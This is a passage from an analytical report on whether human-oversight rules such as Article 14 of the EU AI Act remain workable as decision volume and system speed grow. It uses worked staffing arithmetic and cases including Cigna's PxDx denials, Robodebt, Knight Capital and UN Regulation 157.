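On one reading, a person must be able to judge each output. Point (c) concerns interpreting the output, and point (d) concerns overriding it in a particular situation, which nobody can do sensibly without having looked at it. The purpose in paragraph 2 supports this reading, since fundamental rights belong to individuals and a good average does not help someone whose claim the office wrongly refused. *In Principle* comes close to this reading. It argues that overseers may use software to help them, but not to replace their own awareness of what the system is doing. It also accepts that the requirement may slow or even halt many systems. The benefits office would need 4,000 officers to judge each output properly, and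 with four, each claim would get two and a half seconds.

The other reading is that a person supervises the system as a whole. Paragraph 1 is about overseeing systems, and paragraph 4(a) is about monitoring how they operate. Paragraph 4 requires that people be *enabled* to do certain things, without requiring them to do so in every case. Paragraph 5 requires people to confirm each biometric identification "in addition", which would add much less if paragraph 4 already required a check on every output. Baum and Laux reach a similar result by analysing the concept of oversight. They define an overseer as someone who stands outside the normal chain of decision and can intervene without taking part in every case. They do not aim to interpret the Act's own terms, so their definition supports this reading only indirectly.

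The second reading fits the text better. It does not require an overseer to examine every output, but point (d) does require that the overseer be able to override any of them. A manager who receives a monthly error rate and cannot open individual files would not meet that requirement.

Supervising the system is feasible at high volume, but it leaves most individual mistakes in place. Suppose the four officers stop approving claims and instead examine 40 randomly chosen claims a day, spending 42 minutes on each. In 25 working days, they examine 1,000 claims out of a million. If the software is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, they find about 20 errors. If its error rate doubled, they would find about 40 and could raise the alarm. This supervision is useful, but at its normal error rate the software makes 20,000 errors in the same period, and the officers correct only about 20 of them.

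A fault that affects only a small group is even harder to find this way. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 40 people a day because they have a certain kind of foreign birth certificate. Over 25 working days, the office will refuse 1,000 of them, and the sample will include about one. To the officer, that file will look like any other mistake. In Principle describes an even more distant form of supervision, in which people check that software for awarding pay rises keeps to a defined level of parity but never look at individual awards. Such a check would not reveal that an employee had missed a rise because of a typing error in the file.

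So the second reading needs another way to find individual wrongs. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a listed high-risk system is used to make or help make decisions about them. Some of those people will complain, with the help of the explanation available under Article 86. Baum and Laux suggest dividing the work into layers, with one person watching individual decisions, another reviewing overall patterns, and a third checking compliance. This would help with the birth certificates if the person reviewing patterns compared refusal rates between groups, which is a different task from drawing a random sample.

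It is also not entirely clear *when* the overseer must be able to act. Baum and Laux distinguish between watching in real time, reviewing afterwards and setting limits in advance. A weekly audit can change next week's decisions but not the ones already made. Limits set in advance may be the only workable form of oversight for AI agents, which can act too fast and at too large a scale for the other two. But such limits alone would probably not satisfy Article 14, because points (d) and (e) presuppose someone who can override an output or interrupt the system while it is in use.

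### Whether it protects better than Article 22

Baum and Laux argue that Article 14, if implemented well, may protect people better than Article 22 of the GDPR appears to. The wording of Article 22 concerns whether a human was present in the decision, and a person who only clicks "approve" still counts as present. Article 14 requires the overseer to be effective. On their account, a person who is prepared and able to step in, but leaves most decisions untouched, can provide better oversight than one who approves every decision without judgement.

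Baum and Laux limit their claim to the wording, and the contrast is weaker in practice. The Amsterdam court in the Uber case did not accept symbolic human involvement under Article 22, and EU regulators have taken the same position since 2018.

Article 14 is also harder to avoid than Article 22 of the GDPR, an advantage that matters more as volume grows. A controller can avoid Article 22 altogether by adding a person with some real influence. Under the AI Act, a high-risk system is usually still high-risk when a person makes the final decision, so adding one does not free the deployer from the oversight rules. Article 14(4)(b) even specifically mentions systems that give recommendations to human decision-makers. A provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, but it has to document that assessment beforehand.

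Article 22 of the GDPR gives rights to the person affected, whereas Article 14 sets a requirement for a product. Under Article 22, a refused claimant can demand human intervention in contract and consent cases. Article 14 gives the claimant no such right, and its effect depends mostly on what the provider builds and on the authorities that examine the system.

### An overseer set up to fail

If nobody defines what effective oversight requires, the overseer may be held responsible for failing to do something that nobody could have done. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, analyses Article 14 in a 2026 commentary on the Act. According to Leiden University's summary of the chapter, *Human in the loop* (2026), Fink groups the requirements for effective oversight under the overseer's authority, working environment and comprehension of the system. Workload fits most naturally under working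 environment, although paragraph 4 covers comprehension in much more detail.

In a related podcast, Fink discusses civil servants who are formally accountable for decisions made with AI but lack the time or understanding to influence them, and describes this as setting the human up for failure. If the officers in the benefits office must approve every claim, each signs 10,000 approvals a day, and about 200 are wrong. No officer could find those errors in the two and a half seconds available for each claim. When one of them becomes a scandal, the log will still contain an accurate record of the officer's name, training certificate and authority to refuse.

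The Act does not make the overseer personally liable. Its duties and fines fall on providers and deployers. But an employer can discipline an overseer under ordinary employment rules, and an organisation under pressure has an interest in calling a failure human error. The overseer's risk of being blamed also depends on which reading of Article 14 prevails. It is reasonable to hold someone who supervises the system as a whole responsible for failing to notice that the error rate had doubled, but not for one bad decision among a million.

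Fink proposes defining the goal of oversight in advance and giving people tasks they do well. She considers humans poor at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs but able to provide the "ear" to which affected people are entitled. Officers would then spend much of their day hearing claimants instead of approving recommendations, which is closer to review on request. The accuracy of the other decisions would depend on other safeguards, and Fink warns organisations not to cut those back because a human is present.

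### Does "commensurate" adjust to growth?

A defender of Article 14 could reply that it does not need numerical limits, because oversight measures must already be commensurate with the risks, the autonomy and the context of use. If an office handles a thousand times as many claims, its context has changed and far more people could be harmed, so the same four officers are no longer enough. A fixed limit would suit some systems badly and soon go out of date. In Principle quotes Recital 73, which supports this reply: people should be able to ensure that a system's "impacts are addressed over the system's lifecycle".

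The reply is partly right. An authority that found four officers approving 40,000 claims could argue, without new legislation, that the office's arrangements were not "commensurate". But several conditions would have to be met first.

Growth has to count as an increase in risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The risk per claim has not changed, since every claimant still faces a 2 per cent chance of the same mistake, but the expected number of mistakes across the whole operation has risen from fewer than one a day to 800. Assessing risk across the whole operation makes more sense for a rule about overseeing systems, but paragraph 3 does not mention volume, and a deployer could argue for assessing it per claim.

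Someone also has to reassess the oversight measures after use of the system grows. The provider identifies these measures before sale, and the deployer decides how to staff them. The provider has to manage risks throughout the system's life, so it should notice if customers use the system far more heavily than it expected, but it may not know how many oversight staff each customer employs. The deployer does know, but Article 26 does not expressly require it to review its staffing when its caseload changes.

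More awkwardly, proportionality can also justify *less* oversight per decision. Paragraph 4 requires the five abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". An office told to hire 4,000 officers would say that the cost was out of proportion to the errors they would prevent, and it might be correct. EU regulators used similar logic in their recruitment example under Article 22, where they accepted a huge number of applications as a reason to automate. An authority can cite "commensurate" to demand more oversight, but the word does not settle how much is enough or what to do when no affordable amount of human checking would be enough.

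### The draft standard

A technical standard could settle some of this. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains that if a system conforms to a harmonised standard published in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that it meets the corresponding requirement. The Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By late October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on quality management.

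The standard on human oversight is still a draft. In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026) described oversight as one topic in a planned standard that also covered logging and transparency. Oversight has since become a separate part, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards institute, published the draft in August as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and took comments until 7 October.

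The draft's table of contents covers more of the hidden assumptions than the Act does. DIN lists clauses on the "reaction timeframe", cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, "overload and conflict", testing for automation bias, and reviewing how oversight tasks are assigned. For biometric identification, the draft includes mechanisms to keep the reviewers independent. It has separate categories for continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert and retrospective review, which fits the reading of Article 14 as supervision of the whole system.

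The draft's effect will depend largely on whether its final clauses require providers to state workload figures or only to consider workload. The draft is not specific to any sector, so it is unlikely to set a single maximum caseload, but it could require each provider to calculate one for its own product. It is aimed mainly at providers and leaves the deployer's staffing to the instructions for use. The amended Act also directs the Commission to issue guidelines on applying several provisions, including Articles 14 and 26, and those guidelines could address workload directly.

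### What the 2026 amendment changed

The 2026 amendment did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26, but it delayed both articles. For the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, the date they take effect moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI that forms part of a regulated product, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they made the change because the standards were late and countries were slow to set up national authorities.

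Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and concludes that EU legislators only gave themselves more time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. Someone who thinks it demands too little could also call the changes cosmetic where oversight is concerned, because the legislators reopened the Act and still did not mention workload or pace.

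Some other changes affect oversight indirectly. The Commission can now limit how Articles 9 to 15, including Article 14, apply to certain products whose own safety rules offer equivalent or higher protection. Machinery has moved to a separate regime, and the Commission must write matching requirements for it that apply by August 2028. The general duty to train staff in AI is also softer, as organisations must take measures to support AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the "necessary competence".

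The transitional rule in Article 111 matters most when use of a system grows. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates generally fall under the Act only if their design later changes significantly. Under recital 39, this also covers new copies of the same model. Increased use does not count as a design change, so a private employer could start using a recruitment system first sold in November 2027 and go from screening 1,000 applicants a year to a million without ever coming under Article 26, as long as the provider did not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities, including the one in the benefits office, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

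## Volume: how many decisions a person can review

The number of reviewers an office needs depends on how many cases arrive, how long a proper review takes, and how much of the day each reviewer can spend reviewing.

Reviewers needed = (cases per day × minutes per case) ÷ productive minutes per reviewer

Suppose 10,000 cases arrive each day and each needs ten minutes of review. A reviewer has six productive hours a day, or 360 minutes, after breaks, meetings and email. The cases need 100,000 minutes of work, so the office needs 278 reviewers. If it has five, they have 1,800 minutes between them, or 10.8 seconds per case.

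The office needs 278 reviewers at work every day. If each works only 220 of the office's 250 working days because of leave, illness and training, it must employ 316. The least certain figure is usually the minutes per case. If half the cases take two minutes and half take 18, the average is still ten, but a manager who timed only the easy half would conclude that 56 reviewers were enough.

### What gives way when cases outrun reviewers

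Five reviewers who spend ten minutes on every case finish 180 cases a day. The other 9,820 join a backlog, which reaches about 2.5 million after a working year. A case added to the end of the backlog at that point will wait more than 54 years for review.

A much smaller mismatch also makes the backlog grow without end, only more slowly. The 278 reviewers can finish 10,008 cases a day. If arrivals settle at 10,100 a day, the backlog grows by 92 cases daily.

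An office with just enough staff for its average caseload will still have delays, because cases arrive unevenly and reviewers cannot save idle time for busier periods. In the simplest textbook model, one reviewer faces random arrivals and random review times. The average wait is the average review time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy. If reviews average ten minutes, cases wait an average of 40 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, and 990 minutes at 99 per cent. A large pool of reviewers copes better, because idle reviewers can take cases from busy ones, but it also needs some spare capacity.

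Real backlogs do not grow for 54 years, because somebody steps in. If the office cannot hire, its options follow from another equation:

Reviewers × productive minutes = cases × share reviewed × minutes per reviewed case

The reviewers' total time is fixed, so if the number of cases grows, the share reviewed or the time per case has to fall. Five reviewers can spend ten minutes on 1.8 per cent of the cases or 10.8 seconds on all of them. To spend ten minutes on every case, the office would have to accept only 180 a day.

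If a law requires a person to approve every decision, the organisation cannot review only a sample. If the law also sets a deadline for each decision, the organisation cannot let a backlog build up. It usually wants to maintain the volume of decisions, so reviewers get less time for each case.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second denial

Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, did this for some routine tests. Its PxDx process checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those Cigna accepted as reasons for the test. If it was not, a company doctor signed the denial, often as part of a batch. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in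 two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year.

Reviewing 300,000 denials at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours, or 17 working days for one doctor. At ten minutes each, it would take 50,000 hours and occupy about 200 doctors for the two months. The former Cigna executive who built the system told ProPublica that manual review would require hiring many more medical directors.

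Cigna had previously paid many of these claims without looking at them. Former executives said an ordinary denial, with a nurse's screening and a doctor's review, could cost a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as the tests themselves. In 2014 Cigna estimated that adding one nerve test to the PxDx list would produce about 17,800 denials a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per denial. A review costing a few hundred dollars would have exceeded that saving. The cost of a doctor's time had limited how many small claims Cigna could profitably refuse, although no statute set such a limit.

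Cigna replied publicly that PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it automatically paid 94 per cent of the claims it checked, and that its denials made up less than 1 per cent of all claims. The check took place after treatment, and the patient's doctor could resubmit a claim with a corrected code. In its answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said that its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

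Part of this reply is persuasive. Comparing a code with a list takes no medical training, and software probably does it more reliably than a tired doctor. But then the doctor's signature adds almost nothing, and a claim justified by something outside the codes will still be refused. ProPublica's main example was a Maryland man whose vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover, although the test had found a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the man's records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor who read the medical record overturned the refusal.

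Few patients appeal, so most wrong denials stay in place. Cigna expected 5 per cent of people to appeal against a PxDx denial, which would be 15,000 out of 300,000. Across the US, insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and customers appealed against about 0.2 per cent of them, according to PBS.

No court has settled how long the doctors spent. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that in spring 2025 a federal judge let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition go ahead, partly because Cigna's terms called for a doctor to evaluate medical need. The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' main claim for benefits. The parties were still taking depositions in August 2026, and under the timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they would argue until March 2027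 over whether the case can proceed as a class action.

### California's deadlines for doctors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) bars software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and they must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The rule also covers reviews after treatment. The Act would probably rule out the process that ProPublica described, because a doctor who sees little more than a pair of codes could hardly comply.

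It is less clear how the Act applies to a doctor who opens the file for a minute. Its amendments to the state's Health and Safety Code keep a maximum time for each decision. Once the insurer has the information it needs, it has five business days to decide a request made before or during care, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat. For a review after treatment, it has 30 days. The regulator can impose a penalty for each missed deadline. These provisions set no minimum time for a review and no maximum caseload. The California Department of Insurance's guidance on the Act, *Use of Artificial Intelligence, Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), restates insurers' duties and adds neither limit.

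Evidence from Cigna suggests that the dispute is over a few minutes per case. An article republished by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation, reports that in early 2022 the company's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve treatment in advance. A former medical director recalled colleagues objecting that they could not do the cases properly in that time. A doctor with six productive hours a day can decide 90 cases at four minutes each, or 36 at ten minutes each. The Act does little to help a regulator choose between those figures.

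Two features of the Act make overload less dangerous. Its restriction falls mainly on refusals, so an insurer with too few doctors appears to remain free to approve more claims without a doctor's review. This costs the insurer money but does not leave a patient without cover. Written denials sent to a provider must also give the direct telephone number or extension of the professional responsible. If a doctor signed 121,000 denials in two months and one in 20 led to a call from the provider, the doctor would get about 144 calls every working day, which would take 12 hours at five minutes each.

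### Robodebt, from 20,000 files a year to 20,000 notices a week

Australia's welfare department had compared benefit records with tax records for years before Robodebt. Staff manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment, according to barnoldlaw (2023), a law blog. By Christmas 2016, Robodebt was sending more than 20,000 automated notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal.

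At three hours per file, a hypothetical but modest figure, the old caseload would have occupied about 45 officers for a year. The new weekly rate, kept up all year, would have occupied more than 2,300.

However, the 52-fold jump compares a peak with an average. *Crude and cruel*, an article from ACS, Australia's professional body for computing, reports that 526,000 people received notices. Spread over four years, that is about 130,000 people a year, or six to seven times the old number of files. Even this smaller increase was far more than the old staff could have checked by the old method.

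The scheme also changed which cases the department pursued. When staff time limited it to 20,000 files, it could pick those most likely to contain a real overpayment. The files it added beyond those were, on average, weaker cases. They therefore needed careful review more, but the department had no reviewers for them.

The software divided a person's yearly income by 26 and treated the result as the income for each fortnight. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the other half, would appear to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those on benefits. The software would raise a debt even if the person had reported every dollar correctly. An officer with the payslips could see the mistake at once.

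The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme found it "neither fair nor legal", according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, records the finding that the scheme did not comply with the income rules in the Social Security Act. An officer who applied the same averaging by hand would have broken the same rules, so volume did not make the method unlawful, but it did determine how many people the method reached before the government stopped it. The Australian Government has since promised to put people back at the centre of service delivery, which would require a very large number of staff at anything like 20,000 notices a week.

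### One supervisor for many complaints

Online platforms remove or restrict far more posts than their staff could read. The EU's Digital Services Act therefore requires human involvement later, when a user complains. Article 20 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, requires platforms to reverse a mistaken decision "without undue delay". Article 20(6) requires them to decide complaints under the "supervision" of suitably qualified staff, and not by automation alone.

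Verfassungsblog (2024), a forum for constitutional law, argues that the wording leaves room for people to supervise at a higher level without examining every complaint, although it might seem to require a person to look at each one. It also notes that the choice between these readings could imply enormous investments of labour.

Suppose a platform makes ten million moderation decisions a day and users contest one in a thousand, which produces 10,000 complaints a day. If a person spends ten minutes on each, the platform needs 278 reviewers, as in the first example. If "supervision" instead means watching error rates and sampling some complaints, five people could do it, and the platform would not necessarily need more when complaints double.

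The lighter reading is easier to scale and fits the word "supervision" quite well. It also does not push anybody into approving a complaint every 10.8 seconds. But complaints are already a small subset of decisions, the ones somebody thinks the software got wrong. If software decides most complaints too, a user whose post depends on irony or local slang may never reach a person who understands it. When a law does not require a person to review each original decision, there is a stronger reason to require individual review of complaints, where a few hundred people might be enough.

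### A person for every passenger match

Under EU law on air passenger data, airlines send booking records to a national police unit, whose software compares them with databases and risk criteria. Staff must then review each positive match individually by non-automated means, as European Law Blog's *Repairing the EU Passenger Name Record Directive* explains.

The EU's Court of Justice upheld the directive in case C-817/19, *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), but interpreted it strictly. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, a commentary on the judgment, member states must set clear, precise and objective criteria that let their staff verify a match. These criteria do not specify how long a review must take, but they make it harder to defend confirming a match without properly checking it, because the reviewer should be able to show how the match met them.

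The Court had reason to care about verification. EDRi's *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022) notes that the Court recalled a European Commission figure that five out of six people the automated check flagged were false matches. At that rate, staff must review six matches on average to find one that is genuine. In general, the average number of reviews per genuine match is 1 ÷ (1 − the share of matches that are false). The table shows how much staff time this takes at ten minutes per review.

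| Share of matches that are false | Reviews per genuine match | Staff time per genuine match | Reviewers needed for 100 genuine matches a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 2 | 20 minutes | 6 |
| 5 in 6 | 6 | 1 hour | 17 |
| 99 in 100 | 100 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 278 |

Germany's police unit had 78,179 "technical hits" in 2020, according to *Passenger data at German police* (2021). At ten minutes each, they would take about 13,000 hours to check. A reviewer who works 220 days a year has 1,320 productive hours, so the unit would need about ten full-time reviewers. Air travel was unusually low that year, and difficult matches surely take longer than ten minutes, but a national police force could afford even several times as many reviewers. Individual review is feasible here because the software clears almost all passengers and people check only those it picks out, which means nobody reviews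 the passengers it wrongly clears.

The duty also gives the authorities a reason to improve the software. Many of the German false matches came from similar names and from booking data without a date of birth. Every false match takes staff time, so better data or a better matching program would reduce the workload. If the share of false matches fell from five in six to one in two, the unit could find the same number of genuine matches with a third of the reviews. An organisation whose staff approve everything in seconds gets no such saving from more accurate software.

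The judgment also limited the number of matches. According to *Implementation of the PNR Directive in light of the CJEU judgment* (2025), a statement from the EU's data protection board (EDPB), the Court's conditions include that states may use the system only for terrorism and serious crime and must limit its use on flights within the EU. The Court imposed these limits to protect privacy, but by reducing the number of matches, they also make it more likely that staff can examine each one properly.

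### A software company that doubled its output

In June 2025, a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within twelve months by using AI. It measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes the company has accepted into its software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

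| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. Typical reviewers still commented on about three pull requests a month, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review and to have approved the extra pull requests without it.

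Before that happened, a queue formed. Among pull requests that received a commented human review, the slowest tenth had taken more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold rose to about 114 hours at its peak, then fell to about 73, while the share of changes that received such a review kept falling. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting changes skip substantive human review, and that its reviewers did not get faster. No law required a person to examine each change, so the company could openly reduce the share reviewed. If a rule had required human approval of every change, the easy way to comply would have been to approve changes without comment.

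The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. If human comments had been catching many serious errors that nothing else would catch, the sharp fall in commented reviews should have led to more reversals. This is some evidence that an organisation can cut human review per item without a sudden drop in quality, and it counts against the assumption that less human review always means worse outcomes.

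The study is weaker evidence for dropping review altogether. Automated reviewers took over much of the work, so it compares two kinds of checking and does not test what happens without any. A reversal also happens only after somebody notices a problem, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code. The share of changes reversed stayed constant while volume tripled, so there were still about three times as many reversals. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, and the researchers could not tell whether these fixed old defects or new ones. They say they cannot rule out harm to quality, since their measures do not capture defects, incidents or how easy the code is to maintain.

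Code is also a limited guide for lawmakers dealing with benefit claims or insurance denials. A faulty program often crashes or fails a test, and the company that wrote it suffers the consequences, so it has good reason to fix the fault. But a wrongly refused claimant may just pay the bill, as most of Cigna's patients were expected to do, and the insurer will record the case as closed.

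## Speed: whether a person can act before the harm is done

Human oversight can fail because a system acts too fast, even when the overseer has almost nothing to do. Suppose a software agent pays refunds for an airline, and one employee watches it. On most days nothing goes wrong and the employee has no backlog. Then a faulty update makes the agent send 100 refunds a second to customers who never cancelled. The agent will have sent thousands of these refunds by the time the employee reads the alert, calls a colleague and switches the agent off.

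Extra staff would hardly shorten the reaction time. Ten employees watching the same screen take about as long to react as one, and longer if they stop to confer. Extra staff do help with the volume of work, because ten reviewers can divide up the files and get through ten times as many as one.

### Response time and the intervention window

An overseer's response time has four parts:

Response time = noticing + understanding + deciding + acting

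A person with the power to stop the system can prevent all the harm only if the response time is shorter than the intervention window, which runs from the first visible sign of a fault until its harm is irreversible.

Say the airline's employee takes 10 seconds to notice the alert, 60 to work out what is wrong, 45 to decide that it justifies stopping all refunds, and 5 to press the button. In those 120 seconds the agent makes 12,000 payments. If the bank can recall a payment for up to ten minutes, the airline gets all the money back. If the bank can recall it for only 30 seconds, the last 3,000 payments are recoverable and the other 9,000 are final. For a fault that is visible from the start and repeats at a steady rate:

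Irreversible actions = rate of action × (response time − intervention window)

When a person has almost no time to act before the harm is done, the damage is roughly the rate of action multiplied by the response time. A fault that goes unnoticed at first does more damage, since at 100 payments per second, each unnoticed hour adds 360,000 payments.

An instant stop button would save the airline only 500 payments. An alert that explained the fault would save 4,000 by cutting the time the employee needs to understand it from 60 seconds to 20. An automatic limit of 200 unusual refunds would stop the agent in two seconds, before the employee had noticed anything.

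If the next version of the agent works ten times as fast, the same employee lets through 120,000 payments. To keep the number at 12,000, the employee would have to respond within 12 seconds, which is barely enough time to read the alert. Any rule that relies on a person's power to stop a system therefore makes a hidden assumption about how fast the system acts. Article 14 of the AI Act is one such rule, and it sets no time limit for the stop to take effect. Weapons that defend against fast attacks raise the same problem.

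### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One morning in 2012 its software traded by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed the failure in a 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

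Knight used a program called SMARS to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to exchanges. In late July a technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers. The eighth still had an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the part of the program that counted the shares already traded, and it never retested the old function. The new code reused the setting that had once switched that function on. When orders with that setting reached the eighth server on 1 August, the old function ran and, without a working count, kept sending smaller orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders.

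The software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Senior employees at Knight quickly noticed a large position building up in one account when the market opened, but they took longer to understand why. The account held positions from several sources, and they could not quickly tell where these came from. Their main monitoring tool sent no alerts, did not display the limits that applied, and lagged when trading was heavy. They also had trouble deciding what to do, because Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which caused further orders on those servers to trigger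 the old function as well.

Knight had an earlier chance to act. From about 8.01 that morning, its systems sent staff 97 automated emails that named SMARS and an error involving the old function. The first went out almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9.30 and the faulty trading began, but Knight had not designed the emails as alerts and staff generally did not read them. An organisation that measures its time to intervene from when its computers record a fault can therefore overestimate how long its staff have to act.

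Knight had set a $2 million position limit for the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to the software that sent orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would typically have passed the limit in less than a second. An employee watching a screen could not have enforced the limit that quickly, but a connected control could have blocked further orders at once.

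Even at this speed, people might have prevented most of the harm. The losses built up over forty-five minutes, and a team with clear authority to disconnect first and investigate later might have done so in two or three. The firm lost about $10 million a minute on average, so disconnecting that quickly would have avoided most of the loss. It would also have interrupted service to customers, which is a reason to decide in advance when staff should disconnect.

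### Trading rules that put automatic limits first

The SEC had already adopted a rule for this kind of risk in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, requires brokers with direct access to US markets to have controls that keep orders from entering the market if they would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds. The controls must also stop erroneous orders, such as those that breach price or size limits or appear to be duplicates. A tool that shows staff a breach only after the trade, as Knight's did, does not satisfy the rule.

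Under this rule, people set the thresholds and review the controls at least once a year, and the chief executive certifies that the controls comply. None of these tasks requires anyone to react within seconds.

The rule did not protect Knight because Knight had not followed it. More than a year after the rule began to apply, the firm had still not connected its limits, even though it stood to lose its own money. Its compliance department had led an assessment that found the firm compliant, but the staff had mainly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule.

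*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets more detailed requirements for firms that trade by algorithm. Before using an algorithm, a firm must set limits, including on the number and value of its orders. While the algorithm runs, automatic controls must block orders with abnormal prices or sizes and cap the number of messages the firm sends to the market. After a set number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off and stay off until a designated employee switches it back on.

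That last requirement moves the employee from being on the loop to being in the loop. The algorithm keeps trading if nobody reacts before the limit is reached, but once the limit trips, trading does not resume until somebody acts. Similarly, a firm may submit an individual order that a control has blocked only in exceptional circumstances, after its risk management staff have verified it and a designated person has authorised it. In both cases, the control has already stopped the activity, so a person can take ten minutes to decide without causing further damage.

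The regulation also requires staff to monitor trading in real time, with alerts "within five seconds after the relevant event". A companion European Union regulation for trading venues has the same limit, on the grounds that slower alerts would not be effective. But at Knight's average pace, five seconds meant about 7,400 trades, so even an alert that arrives on time comes after some of the damage. Software must meet the five-second limit, but the regulation sets no fixed time for the human response. Firms must act "as soon as possible" after an alert, and a recital allows for a reasonable level of efficiency and expense. This flexibility is sensible only because the automatic limits should already have contained the loss.

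Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. A separate provision requires them to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market. Both powers limit further losses, but neither would have reversed the 4 million trades Knight had already completed.

One requirement resembles the multiplication test. Each year, a firm must check that its systems and controls can cope with twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months. These controls include real-time monitoring, in which people take part. Neither Article 22 of the GDPR nor Article 14 of the AI Act requires an organisation to check whether its human reviewers could cope with double the work.

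Regulators still treat automatic limits as the main protection. In February 2026 the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, published non-binding guidance, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, which draws on a 2024 review of firms' pre-trade controls. That review followed a sudden crash in Nordic stock markets in 2022, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II*. Under the guidance, firms must have "hard" blocks, which stop an order automatically, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. ESMA strongly recommends "soft" blocks, which alert a trader, but does not require them.

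### Ten seconds to take the wheel

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways without the driver's constant attention. Countries adopted it in 2020 for speeds of up to 60 kilometres an hour. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 and allowed automated lane changes.

When such a system reaches its limits, it prompts the driver to take over and keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver does not respond, the system carries out a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which normally means slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on. It must wait at least ten seconds after the prompt before starting this manoeuvre, unless the system or the vehicle has a severe failure. If the end of its operating area is foreseeable, such as a motorway exit, the system must prompt the driver early enough for the car to stop in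 time even if the driver never responds.

The system therefore has to keep the car safe for those ten seconds, in which the car covers 167 metres at 60 kilometres an hour and 361 metres at 130. When the speed limit was raised, the minimum stayed the same because drivers still needed as long to take over, so the system had to cope with more than twice the distance. If a collision is imminent, the system must brake or steer away by itself, because a request to the driver would come too late.

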